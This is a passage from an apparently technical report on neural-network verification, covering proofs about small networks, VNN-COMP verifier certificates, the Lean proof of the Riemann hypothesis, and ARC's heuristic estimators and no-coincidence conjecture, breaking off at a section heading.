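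The saving comes from not multiplying the number of neurons by the number of inputs. The layer has 512 neurons and takes in 128 values, so running it on all 3,481 inputs takes on the order of 3,481 × 512 × 128 operations, or 228 million. Doubling the number of neurons would add 228 million more. Computing the error bound takes a number of steps proportional to 512 + 59, the number of neurons plus the number of possible answers, so the same doubling would add only about 512 steps.

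The bound is loose, however. For the network's four frequencies, the true error is between 3% and 5% of the integral's typical size, while the proven upper bounds are between 48% and 70%. Replacing the integral with zero gives a trivial bound of 100%. Yip and colleagues attribute the looseness to an incomplete understanding of the integration. The rectangles are unevenly placed, and the errors from crowded spots partly cancel those from neighboring sparse ones. The team doesn't know how to calculate this effect efficiently.

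They trained 151 such networks, and in 100 of them every neuron had matching input and output frequencies. In these 100 networks, the true errors were small for 82% of the frequencies, and for those frequencies the proof almost always gave a tighter bound than the trivial one.

Analysing the layer also explained why the scores of these supposed pizza networks look more like clock scores. A pure pizza network would perform poorly when a and b are on opposite sides of a circle, because the halfway point is then close to the centre and all the scores shrink. Yip and colleagues found that most neurons also respond weakly to a second frequency, twice the main one, which raises the right answer's score in these cases.

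The proof bounds the non-linear half of the ReLU, handles the linear half separately and leaves out some smaller terms, so it does not yet guarantee the whole network's accuracy.

### Later work

Others have since tried to unify the rival explanations of modular addition. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clock and pizza networks both narrow down the answer as in the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, for example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each frequency picks out a set of approximate candidates, and the right answer is the one that all the sets share. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* also concludes that clock and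 pizza are one mechanism. McCracken and colleagues support their explanation with theorems about idealised neurons and measurements on many trained networks, but they don't use it to prove an accuracy guarantee for a particular network.

Yip and colleagues described their approach as highly labour-intensive, because people had to work out the mathematics by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), which Gross co-wrote, gives a general method for turning a crosscoder into a proof. At each neuron, the proof keeps only the strongest feature and counts the influence of all the others as error. In ordinary crosscoders for a small story-writing language model, the strongest feature accounted for only 30% of the total influence on average. Penalising the other features during the crosscoder's training raised this to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy, and to 92% if the crosscoder's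 error was allowed to grow by a quarter.

The recipe gives non-trivial bounds within a single MLP layer, but not for the whole model. At each layer, the proof has to multiply the error so far by the largest factor by which the layer could amplify it, then add the layer's own error.

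## Solver certificates for ReLU networks, and proofs that nobody reads

The proofs about Max-of-K, finite groups and modular addition all began with people working out how a network does its task. A neural-network verifier is a program that skips this step. It takes a network, a range of inputs and a claim about the outputs, and searches the range for a counterexample. If it finds one, anyone can run the network on it and see that the claim is false. If it rules out every input in the range, the claim is true, but no single input can show that. Some verifiers therefore record why each part of the range contains no counterexample. This record is called a certificate, and checking it doesn't require understanding the network either.

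### A certificate worked out by hand

Take a network with a single input x, which can be anything from −1 to 1, and two ReLU units:

output = 3 × ReLU(x) + ReLU(1 − 2x)

The claim is that the output always stays below 4. Bounding each term separately only proves that the output is at most 6, because each term can reach 3. But the first term reaches 3 only at x = 1, and the second only at x = −1.

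A ReLU unit is on when it passes its input through and off when it outputs zero. Once we fix the state of both units, the output is a linear formula in x. There are four combinations, and in each of them a counterexample would have to satisfy three inequalities:

- A: 1 − x ≥ 0, because x is at most 1.
- B: 1 + x ≥ 0, because x is at least −1.
- C: output − 4 ≥ 0, because a counterexample breaks the claim.

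We can show that this is impossible by multiplying each inequality by a nonnegative number and adding the results. If x cancels and leaves a negative number on the left, no input can satisfy all three inequalities.

| First unit | Second unit | Output | Multipliers for A, B and C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | x + 1 | 1, 0, 1 | −2 ≥ 0 |
| on | off | 3x | 3, 0, 1 | −1 ≥ 0 |
| off | on | 1 − 2x | 0, 2, 1 | −1 ≥ 0 |
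| off | off | 0 | 0, 0, 1 | −4 ≥ 0 |

In the second row, for example, 3 × (1 − x) + (3x − 4) = −1. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution, so every impossible branch has a certificate of this kind.

The full certificate is a tree that splits on the first unit, then on the second, and has a list of multipliers at each of its four leaves. The checker does the additions and confirms that each split covers both states of the unit.

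### How a certificate outgrows its network

A ReLU unit is undecided if some allowed inputs turn it on and others turn it off. Each undecided unit can double the number of branches, so a network with m of them may need a tree with 2<sup>m</sup> leaves. Each network in ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions, has 300 units and about 13,000 weights. If all 300 units were undecided, the full tree would have about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> leaves.

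Verifiers avoid many of these branches by bounding several cases at once. In the example, for x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(1 − 2x) never rises above the line 3(1 − x)/2. Three times the first line plus the second is 3 for every x, so the output can't exceed 3, which proves the claim without any splitting. A branch-and-bound verifier tries such a bound first and splits a unit only if the bound is too loose.

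Bounds don't always help. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A counterexample is quick to check, but a method that always found one when it existed, in time that grew no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, would give similarly fast solutions to a huge class of other hard problems. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists, or that every true claim about these networks has a short certificate in any format.

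Some of the networks in VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers, illustrate why verification is difficult, because verifying them means solving a logic puzzle. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Edoardo Manino built them. Each puzzle is a list of conditions such as "p is true or q is false or r is true", and solving it means determining whether all the conditions can hold at once. The network has one input per variable. One output reaches 1 only if every condition holds, and another reveals any input that is neither 0 nor 1. A counterexample exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

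Manino designed these networks, which have at most 35,000 weights, so he knows what every unit does. That knowledge doesn't make the puzzles any easier. A person can fully understand how a network works without having a short proof of what it will never do.

Searches on practical problems can also be very large. According to Wizwand's table of published results, *Neural Network Verification on lsnc VNN-COMP*, the verifier α,β-CROWN went through about 142 million subproblems to prove 40 claims about the stability of neural-network controllers, or 3.6 million per claim. A newer method, Clip-and-Verify, needed 5.3 million in total. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) explains that this method discards the parts of a subproblem that can't contain a counterexample.

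### Checking the verifier

A verifier is a complicated program and may have bugs, so its report that a search found no counterexample isn't a proof. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) adapts a verifier to write its certificate while it searches. When the solver finds that a variable's lower bound is above its upper bound, it records the multipliers used to derive the contradiction. The certificate may also contain lemmas, which are bounds that the verifier derives once and reuses in every branch below that point, as *PICID* (2025) illustrates.

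The original checker for these certificates had no guarantee of correctness. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a replacement written in Imandra, a system that can also prove properties of programs.

Certificates do not yet cover all the methods that verifiers use. Elboher, Isac and colleagues point out in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks (Extended Abstract)* that verifiers handle realistic networks by reasoning about simplified versions of them, which existing proof-producing tools could not do. They propose a certificate in two parts, one proving the claim about the simplified network and the other proving that the claim carries over to the original.

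VNN-COMP doesn't yet require certificates for true claims, though Ladner and colleagues call this a longer-term goal. The organisers run every counterexample, but a wrong verdict of "true" may go unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample. In 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. One of them, SobolBox, tries many inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs and may report a claim as true, without proving it, if it finds no violation. It scored full points this way on 115 of the 139 true claims about ACAS Xu.

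Rounding is also a problem, as it was for the Max-of-K proofs. Earlier competitions allowed for it by accepting counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by a small margin, so two tools could give opposite verdicts and both be right under the rules. Under the 2026 rules, such a counterexample no longer counts against a tool that reports a proof.

### What verifiers can now prove

α,β-CROWN won in both 2025 and 2026. In the main part of the 2026 competition, it settled 3,164 of 3,373 claims, proving 1,982 true and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The table gives the best result by any tool on four of the tests.

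| Networks | Weights | Claim | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | The advice obeys a given rule over a whole range of flight situations | 186 of 186 |
| Predicting when aircraft parts will wear out | 60,000–262,000 | The prediction stays within limits, or changes in the right direction, as sensor readings change | 62 of 62 |
| Generating pictures of a car at a given distance | 0.5–68 million | A second network's estimate of the distance stays close to the one requested | 20 of 21 |
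| Sorting small photographs into 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | Small changes to the pixels don't change the answer | 160 of 200 |

Three tools settled all the ACAS Xu claims, with a limit of 116 seconds per claim. When researchers first verified these networks, some claims took days to check, and the checks on others never finished.

The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million weights. But size alone is a poor measure of how hard a network is to verify. The image generators have up to 68 million weights but only five inputs, and each claim lets those inputs vary only slightly. Transformers remain hard to verify, and the competition's vision transformers have two or three layers, at most 76,000 weights and an accuracy of about 60%. Nearly a third of the claims in the main part of the competition concern language, but the verified networks are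 classifiers with about 4,000 weights. Their inputs are numbers that a separate, unverified language model produces from each sentence.

Most of the claims about images cover only small changes to a single picture, so researchers assess a classifier's overall performance by repeating the proof for many pictures. Ladner and colleagues report that a network trained to resist small changes classifies 83.5% of 10,000 test images correctly. For 66.0% of the 10,000, α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer is right and stays right when every pixel changes by up to 2/255 of its full range. For a similar network and changes of up to 8/255, the figures are 57.2% and 35.5%. Unlike the Max-of-K guarantees, these percentages don't cover all possible inputs.

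### Mathematical proofs that nobody can survey

In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a solver to find out how far one can colour the whole numbers red or blue without any Pythagorean triple being all one colour. A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, with a² + b² = c². Such a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. A single example proves the first part. To prove the second, the solver split the problem into many cases, much as a network verifier does, and produced a proof of roughly 200 terabytes. A program checked the proof, but nobody can learn from reading it why the colouring becomes impossible at 7,825.

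The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is also too long to read. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with the company's AI model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, with no written version for people. The next day, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. By then, dozens of people had compiled it, and two tools had confirmed that it proves the accepted statement of the hypothesis. Several independent checkers had also accepted it, including two that come with proofs of their own soundness. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that one checker needed only about 28 minutes.

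A reader can learn what the code proves without reading most of it. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, shows that two files contain the whole claim and the other 175,185 support it. Anyone who understands the claim and trusts the checkers can use the result.

Understanding why it is true takes much longer. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components and finds one hard estimate, followed by two well-understood steps. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is a 265-page draft guide that still relies on 13 statements it doesn't prove. The formal proof helps with this work, because people can trace exactly which parts depend on which.

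A certificate is not evidence for the explanation that comes with it. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on a different result, OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. They showed that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written proof published with it. Similarly, a certificate that small changes to the input won't alter a network's answer is not evidence for a theory of how the network recognises cats. The checker that Wu and colleagues built for group multiplication does test a theory, because it derives its bound from that theory.

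### From 17 million lines to 76,000

On 25 November, five days after the first proof, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a version they had rewritten with Claude. It proves the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. A more readable version has about 300,000 lines. Rubinstein checked the shorter version, and six checkers accepted it.

Deleting unused code would not have shortened the proof this much. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that volunteers who tried could remove at most about 8%, and their trimmed version never compiled. The final argument made up only 6.6% of the original, and the rest built the mathematical tools for it. Most of the original length therefore came from how Alpöge and Claude built the proof rather than from what the theorem required.

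A huge first certificate for a network is likewise weak evidence for the irreducibility objection, since a much shorter one may exist. Automatic trimming shortens network certificates more than it shortened the Riemann proof. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* describes a method that cuts certificates by 37% to 82% by removing facts the proof doesn't need. But the larger reductions again come from finding a different argument, as with the cubic proof for Max-of-K.

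The comparison has limits. The Riemann hypothesis takes one line to state, whereas a claim about a network includes all of its weights, and a checker will usually have to read them. Mathematicians also had good reason to expect some structure behind the hypothesis, but nobody knows how much of a trained network's behaviour has comparable structure behind it.

### Whether labour was the obstacle

AI has made long formal proofs much easier to produce. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Such proofs used to take experts years. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

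Labour never limited solver certificates, because the search is automatic, but it did limit the building of verifiers, where AI has already made a difference. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, the runner-up at VNN-COMP 2026, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It settled 3,108 claims, only 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, which builds on research going back to 2018. On a test that included claims α,β-CROWN had previously failed to settle, Vibecheck settled 33 of 60 and α,β-CROWN settled 38. AI made it possible to build a verifier close to the best existing one with little labour, but that verifier still could not settle the claims that are hard for both.

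Labour matters more for compact proofs, since Yip and colleagues had to work out the mathematics by hand. An AI system that can write 17 million lines of number theory could probably do much of that work, and might find patterns in the weights that people have missed. Structureless noise would still make the bounds loose.

Proofs about software also have two advantages over proofs about trained networks. Programmers usually have a reason to think their code works, and a proof can follow that reason. People can also define exactly what it means for a program never to make a memory error, but nobody has a formal definition of a picture of a cat. This is why many of the competition's claims are only that a network's answer stays the same when its input changes slightly.

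## The same transformer estimated without proof

A proof about a network has to allow for the worst case, even if it never occurs. As a result, even the cubic proof for the Max-of-K transformers guarantees an accuracy 5 to 11 percentage points below the true figure. *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (Gabriel Wu, 2024) estimates the accuracy of a network of the same design from its weights, without proving anything. The estimate comes with no bound on its error, but for a well-trained network it differed from the true accuracy by about 0.002 percentage points.

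### Why a lack of structure is hard to prove

Some image classifiers contain a neuron that responds to curves and passes its signal to a later curve-detecting neuron. Researchers can see this in the weights between the two. ARC uses this pair to show what a proof would require. The later neuron also receives signals from many other neurons, any of which might cancel the first one's signal. Researchers consider it reasonable to assume that no cancelling neuron exists until someone finds one, but a proof would have to rule it out. A large network has a vast number of possible interactions like this, and most have nothing to do with how it does its task.

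The digits of π pose the same problem. To prove that 0 makes up a tenth of them in the long run, a mathematician would have to rule out every pattern that could make that share higher or lower. Computing more digits can't do that, because the sequence is infinite. ARC's other examples include cryptographic hash functions, which scramble data, and the spread of a gas through a room. In each case, the expected behaviour seems to come from a lack of structure, and ARC regards proving that lack as out of reach.

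Mathematicians can now prove part of one guess that assumes a lack of structure. The guess is that certain signs behave like coin tosses, where a whole number gets +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number (12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three, so it gets −1). If they do, the signs almost cancel out over a long stretch. A later ARC overview gave this as an example of an assumption that nobody had proved but that would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis implies that the signs cancel almost as well as coin tosses would, so the proof of it that the Lean community certified in November 2026 settles that part of the guess. The first proof was too long to read, although the guess can be made in one sentence.

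An argument that falls short of proof can still be very long. In its *Research update* on its theoretical work, the Alignment Research Center hopes for short arguments about those properties of large models that have no short proof, where "short" means about as large as the model.

### Independent until someone points out a connection

Instead of bounding an interaction that nobody has examined, ARC's approach assumes that there isn't one. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, call this default the presumption of independence. If we know nothing about how two events A and B are related, we estimate

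P(A and B) ≈ P(A) × P(B)

and revise the estimate when someone points out a connection.

Take a circuit with three inputs, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each of which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. The circuit is

(x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃)

Each of the gates in brackets outputs 1 a quarter of the time, so the first guess for the whole circuit is 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. But both gates use x₂. If the first gate outputs 1, then x₂ is 1, so the second gate outputs 1 whenever x₃ is 1, which happens half the time. The revised estimate is 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8. This is exact, because only one of the eight possible inputs makes the circuit output 1.

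A sound method that ignored how the gates are related could prove only that the answer lies between 0 and 1/4, because two events that each happen a quarter of the time could never coincide or always coincide. That range is too wide to be of much use. The guess of 1/16 is more precise, but it is half the true value, and the guess alone doesn't reveal the error.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu work through a slightly more complicated circuit, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two earlier gates does. This happens for 25% of inputs. Each earlier gate outputs 1 for three-eighths of inputs, so treating the two as independent gives 30/64, or about 47%. That estimate is too high because the gates share an input and usually agree.

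In larger problems, people may keep finding corrections to an estimate. For example, a number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm, so the first guess for the chance that x and x + 2 are both prime is 1/(ln N)². But if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Together, all the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30%, and the result appears to agree with counts of actual primes. The first guess for x and x + 1 is also 1/(ln N)², but one of the two numbers is always even, so they can't both be prime unless x is 2.

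### Wu's estimate for the Max-of-K network

Wu's network picks the largest of ten numbers, each with 64 possible values. He used only sequences in which no number appears twice. He also measured soft accuracy, the average probability the network gives to the right answer.

Wu's calculation roughly follows the cubic proof. It starts from the same kind of tables of attention scores and effects on the answers, and it also groups inputs by their largest and last numbers. The cubic proof uses the most harmful distractors in each group, whereas Wu works out how the attention scores are spread over all the distractors that could occur. His program stores this spread as ten numbers: the average of the lowest tenth of the scores, the average of the next tenth, and so on. To combine two spreads, it combines all 100 pairs of values, sorts the results and averages them in groups of ten.

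The spreads of attention scores are exact apart from this averaging. After that, the program assumes independence in several places:

- The attention scores of the different numbers in a sequence don't affect one another.
- The attention that a distractor gets is unrelated to its effect on the answers, although both depend on which number it is.
- The largest number, the distractors and the direct route from the last number affect each answer's score independently.
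- The scores of the 64 possible answers are independent of one another.

Wu's program averages over the possible orders of the numbers, whereas the cubic proof assumes the worst-case order. The program also gives each answer its own spread of scores. ARC describes it as approximating the error terms that the proof would have bounded.

The table compares the two methods for sequences of ten numbers. The figures measure slightly different things, so only the size of the gaps is worth comparing.

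| | Cubic proof | Wu's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | Average over many | One, trained for a long time |
| Inputs | All sequences | Sequences without repeated numbers |
| Measure | Share of right answers | Average probability given to the right answer |
| True value | 99.88% | 99.990% |
| Result | At least 91.4% | About 99.992% |
| How the cost grows | v³k² | v³ + v² log k |

Wu's result is less impressive than it looks, because guessing 100% would have been wrong by only 0.01 percentage points. The network gives wrong answers a total probability of about 0.010%. Wu estimated 0.008%, which is about a fifth too low.

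He then made the test harder by adding random noise to every weight. Over 100 damaged copies of the network, his estimates were on average about 2.5 percentage points too high, still well below the 8.5 points the cubic proof loses on undamaged networks. The estimates consistently fell when he stored each spread as more than ten numbers, likely because averaging over a tenth of the cases hides the few extreme ones that cause mistakes. If so, the method is least accurate on rare failures.

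Sampling would also have been faster. With 400 random runs, the typical error in soft accuracy is at most 2.5 points, and the network is so small that a computer can do those runs in well under a second. Wu's program took about three seconds. He also strongly suspected that his argument would exceed the limit ARC had in mind for explanations scored in bits.

### Estimates that fail without warning

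Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, acknowledges that estimates of this kind often have no provable limit on their error. One of his examples is the number of completed sudoku grids. Each of a grid's nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes must contain all the digits from 1 to 9. A randomly filled row does so with probability 9!/9<sup>9</sup>, or just under one in a thousand, and the same is true of a column or a box. Treating all 27 conditions as independent gives

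9<sup>81</sup> × (9!/9<sup>9</sup>)<sup>27</sup> ≈ 0.00003

valid grids. The true number is about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup>. Starting from grids whose boxes are already correct raises the estimate to about 15,000, which is still too low by a factor of more than 10<sup>17</sup>.

A finished sudoku shows that the first estimate is wrong, but other failures are harder to spot. Christiano and colleagues apply the presumption of independence to a³ + b³ = c³, where a, b and c are positive whole numbers. Under this presumption, solutions exist with probability 1, and about three are expected with numbers up to a million, but the equation has no solutions. Even if the prediction were right, a search up to a million would have about a 5% chance of finding nothing, so an empty search is only a hint that something is wrong.

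The estimate fails because solutions aren't independent. A formula turns any solution into a larger one, and a more careful analysis shows that every large solution comes from a smaller one in this way. So if there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the estimated probability drops from 1 to 0. The original estimate accounted only for bad luck, not for the possibility that someone would notice a new connection.

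ARC replies that a thorough search for structure can replace worst-case bounds. Once people or programs have searched hard enough and accounted for everything they found, the conclusion should be robust. Number theory gives some support for this, since Christiano, Neyman and Xu would regard any large revision to the twin prime estimate as a major surprise. But mathematicians have studied the primes for thousands of years, far longer than anyone will have studied a newly trained network. ARC proposes scoring explanations in bits to judge whether a search has left anything to find.

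Direct tests can also expose a bad estimate if the behaviour is common enough. Wu found his 2.5-point error by running the damaged networks on random inputs. Such tests don't work for very rare events, which are one of ARC's main reasons for wanting these estimates. It would take about 2<sup>256</sup> random inputs to distinguish a circuit that outputs 1 with probability 2<sup>−256</sup> from one that does so with probability 2<sup>−512</sup>.

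### True facts chosen to mislead

Someone who points out structure can also choose what to leave out. The danger is easy to calculate in an example from *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), which adds up the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before any roots are worked out, the best guess for each digit is 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, so the estimate for the sum is 90. The digit for √101 is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5. Once all twenty digits are known, the estimate equals the true total of 78.

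Suppose that someone who knows every digit reveals only the nine that are 5 or more. These add up to 60, and the other eleven still count as 4.5 each, so the estimate rises to 109.5. Revealing only the eleven digits below 5 would lower it to 58.5. Every revealed digit is correct and could come with a proof, but both estimates are further from the true sum of 78 than the guess of 90, which used no digits.

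Sound proofs don't have this weakness, because leaving facts out of a proof may weaken the bound but can't make it false.

Letting two opponents take turns doesn't always solve the problem either. Christiano and colleagues showed this in 2022 with an infinite sum, and a smaller version works the same way. Take 300 hidden numbers, of which 100 are 2 and 200 are −1, so the total is 0. The estimating program assumes that each number has a one in three chance of being 2, so it counts each hidden number as the average, 0. One side reveals a 2 at each turn, and the other reveals a −1. After 100 turns each, the estimate is 200 − 100 = 100, because the program still counts the 100 hidden numbers as 0 although they are all −1.

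They conclude that anyone who relies on such an estimate also has to consider how the arguments were selected, which an estimator that receives only the arguments can't do. They expect this problem to affect only "poorly behaved" quantities, and acknowledge that if it affected quantities in general, it would call the whole project into question.

Wu's estimator offers little evidence on this point. He built the argument into the program, so nobody could give it a misleading selection of facts. He wasn't worried that he had cherry-picked the method himself, because it had few parts to adjust and he didn't use its results to decide how to change it.

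A network's structure could also be hidden. According to ARC, most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, even a very thorough search of the finished network could fail to find the structure. ARC therefore wants to record structure as it appears during training, which would also avoid relying on an interested party to point it out.

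### What a coherent estimator must satisfy

ARC wants a program that revises estimates by fixed rules instead of by human judgement. Christiano and colleagues proposed six conditions for it in 2022:

- If the quantity is a stated constant, the estimate equals that constant.
- The estimate of a sum is the sum of the estimates.
- A proof that a quantity is at least zero keeps its estimate at or above zero.
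- Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
- Repeating or reordering arguments changes nothing.
- If there is no reason to think that two quantities are related, the estimate of their product is the product of their estimates.

They knew of no estimator that met all six. Their best attempt tracks a chosen list of correlations and treats the others as zero. Suppose X, Y and Z each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and Y has a correlation of 0.9 with both X and Z. If the correlation between X and Z isn't on the list, the program estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² as −1.2, which is impossible because squares are never negative. X and Z must be correlated with each other because both are so closely correlated with Y. A better guess for the missing correlation is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which raises the estimate to 0.42. For more complicated relationships among many quantities, they did not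 know how to make such corrections in a reasonable amount of time.

The 2024 paper adds the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it can predict that new arguments will probably raise its estimate, it should already have raised it. Christiano and colleagues write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π. If Π′ is a smaller set taken from Π, they require that

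G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

In the square-root example, before anyone works out the digit for √101, the program's best guess of its next estimate should be its current estimate, 90. A second condition is that its estimates of other quantities shouldn't help predict the error either.

A program could meet the first condition by treating questions about its own output as a special case, without being good at other estimates. Both conditions are also hard to design an estimator around, because even the simplest test involves the program's estimate of its own output. The researchers therefore tried a more objective standard, which they call accuracy. Over a given collection of problems, the estimator's errors should average zero and be uncorrelated with certain simple predictors.

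This standard caused trouble in both problems they tried. The first concerned the average product of several related random quantities, and they proved that combining even a few simple estimates by the usual statistical method can be intractable. The second was to estimate the permanent of a square table of numbers. To calculate a permanent, you take one entry from each row so that no two share a column, multiply them, and add up the products for every possible choice. If both rows of a table are (4, 0), the permanent is 4 × 0 + 0 × 4 = 0. An estimate based on the row totals gives 8, one based on the column totals gives 0, and one based on the table's total gives 8. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives the correct value, 0.

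This way of combining the three estimates seems reasonable for any table without negative entries, but it doesn't meet the accuracy standard. The usual statistical combination does, but it can give a negative estimate for such a table. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) therefore rejected accuracy as a way to make the principle precise and left open what should replace it. The conditions on sums and proofs have held up, but ARC researchers know of estimators that meet both and still behave unreasonably.

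During 2024, ARC moved most of its effort to a different approach, which models the statistics of a network's internal activity. By the time of its later overview, ARC was testing whether estimators could at least match sampling on networks with random weights. It still did not fully understand how an estimator should respond when someone points out structure.

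## Random reversible circuits: does every surprising regularity have a checkable reason?

ARC's approach assumes independence until someone points out a connection, so it works only if there is a connection to find. Suppose a network never does something that the default estimate predicts it will do often. If no argument of manageable size explains this, the estimate will stay wrong however long people search. ARC believes that all such surprises have good explanations. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano describes this as one of the two bets behind ARC's plan. In 2023, ARC stated part of this belief as a precise conjecture about circuits.

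### Gowers's no-coincidence principle

The conjecture formalises an idea of the mathematician Timothy Gowers. In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, Gowers (2023) asks why mathematicians are almost certain of some statements that nobody has proved. One is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 4 is the sum of two odd primes. Computers have confirmed it up to 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>, but Gowers finds it more convincing that the number of ways to write an even number as a sum of two primes very closely matches a prediction. The prediction assumes that primes behave like randomly chosen numbers, apart from constraints such as not being divisible by 3. It implies, for example, that even multiples of 3 have about twice as many ways as other even numbers of similar size. Because the match is so close, a large even number with no ways would be an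 enormous exception.

Mathematicians also believe that π is normal, which means that every sequence of digits turns up as often as it would in a random string. Gowers argues that if π favoured some digits, there would be a reason, and almost any reason he can imagine would have an obvious effect within the first million digits. He cites a calculation of 62.8 trillion digits that showed no sign of a pattern.

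A reason can also explain why a pattern stops. The number e<sup>π√163</sup> is 262537412640768743.99999999999925…, so someone who calculated only twelve decimal places would probably take it for a whole number. It equals the whole number 640,320³ + 744 plus some extremely small terms, which explains both why the nines appear and why they end.

Gowers concludes that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason, though not necessarily a proof. He limits this claim to natural statements, because anyone can invent artificial ones, and he devotes much of his paper to trying to say what "natural" means.

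### A conjecture about circuits

In the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), Eric Neyman avoids the question of naturalness by choosing one property of circuits that is far too unlikely to arise by chance. A circuit sends 0s and 1s along wires through simple gates. In a reversible circuit, no gate turns two different inputs into the same output, so the circuit's output always determines its input. Each circuit C in the conjecture maps 3n bits to 3n bits. It has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros.

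The conjecture is that there is a checker V that receives a circuit C and an advice string π, runs in polynomial time (at most some fixed power of the circuit's size) and meets two conditions:

- For every circuit C with property P, there is a π of polynomial length that makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

Neyman suggests random circuits with n² layers. Each layer connects the 3n wires at random to n gates, and each gate is a random choice from the 40,320 reversible gates with three inputs and three outputs.

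To see how unlikely property P is, take n = 20. About a trillion inputs (2<sup>40</sup>) end in 20 zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle of all possible strings, each of these inputs has about a one in a million chance of producing an output that ends in 20 zeros. About a million of them should do so, and the chance that none does is

(1 − 2<sup>−20</sup>)<sup>2<sup>40</sup></sup> ≈ e<sup>−2<sup>20</sup></sup> ≈ 10<sup>−455,000</sup>

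There are fewer than 10<sup>70,000</sup> circuits of the suggested size, so none of them should have the property by luck alone. The comparison only works for large circuits. At n = 10 the chance is about 10<sup>−445</sup>, but there are more than 10<sup>4,600</sup> circuits, so many would have the property by luck.

Some large circuits have this property for a reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has it because the final zeros become ones. According to the conjecture, each such circuit has a fairly short π that accounts for the property. Neyman thinks a π roughly as long as the circuit's description is probably enough, which is close to the length ARC allows for explanations of networks.

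### What goes wrong without each condition

V could meet the first condition alone by accepting everything, or the second alone by rejecting everything. With unlimited time, V would need no advice, because it could run the circuit on every input that ends in n zeros.

ARC's earlier drafts failed in less obvious ways. In one, the circuits had a single output bit, and the supposedly surprising property was that this bit was always 1. V could test for that by running the circuit on a few inputs. The property also wasn't surprising, because deep random circuits of ordinary gates tend to give the same output for every input. ARC then tried circuits with 2n input bits and n output bits that never output all zeros. A few test runs can't detect this property, because a typical input has only a 2<sup>−n</sup> chance of giving all zeros. But the circuits' outputs still tended not to depend on the input.

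A reversible circuit's output always depends on its input, because different inputs give different outputs. Each possible output therefore comes from exactly one input, so every reversible circuit outputs all zeros for some input. This is why property P restricts the input as well as the output.

The estimate of P's rarity also relies on random reversible circuits behaving like random shuffles, and theorists have made substantial progress toward proving this. For example, *Incompressibility and spectral gaps of random circuits* (Chen, Haah and colleagues, 2024) proves a minimum speed at which random gates mix up the inputs that doesn't depend on how many inputs one considers together.

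### Why the checker may sometimes be wrong

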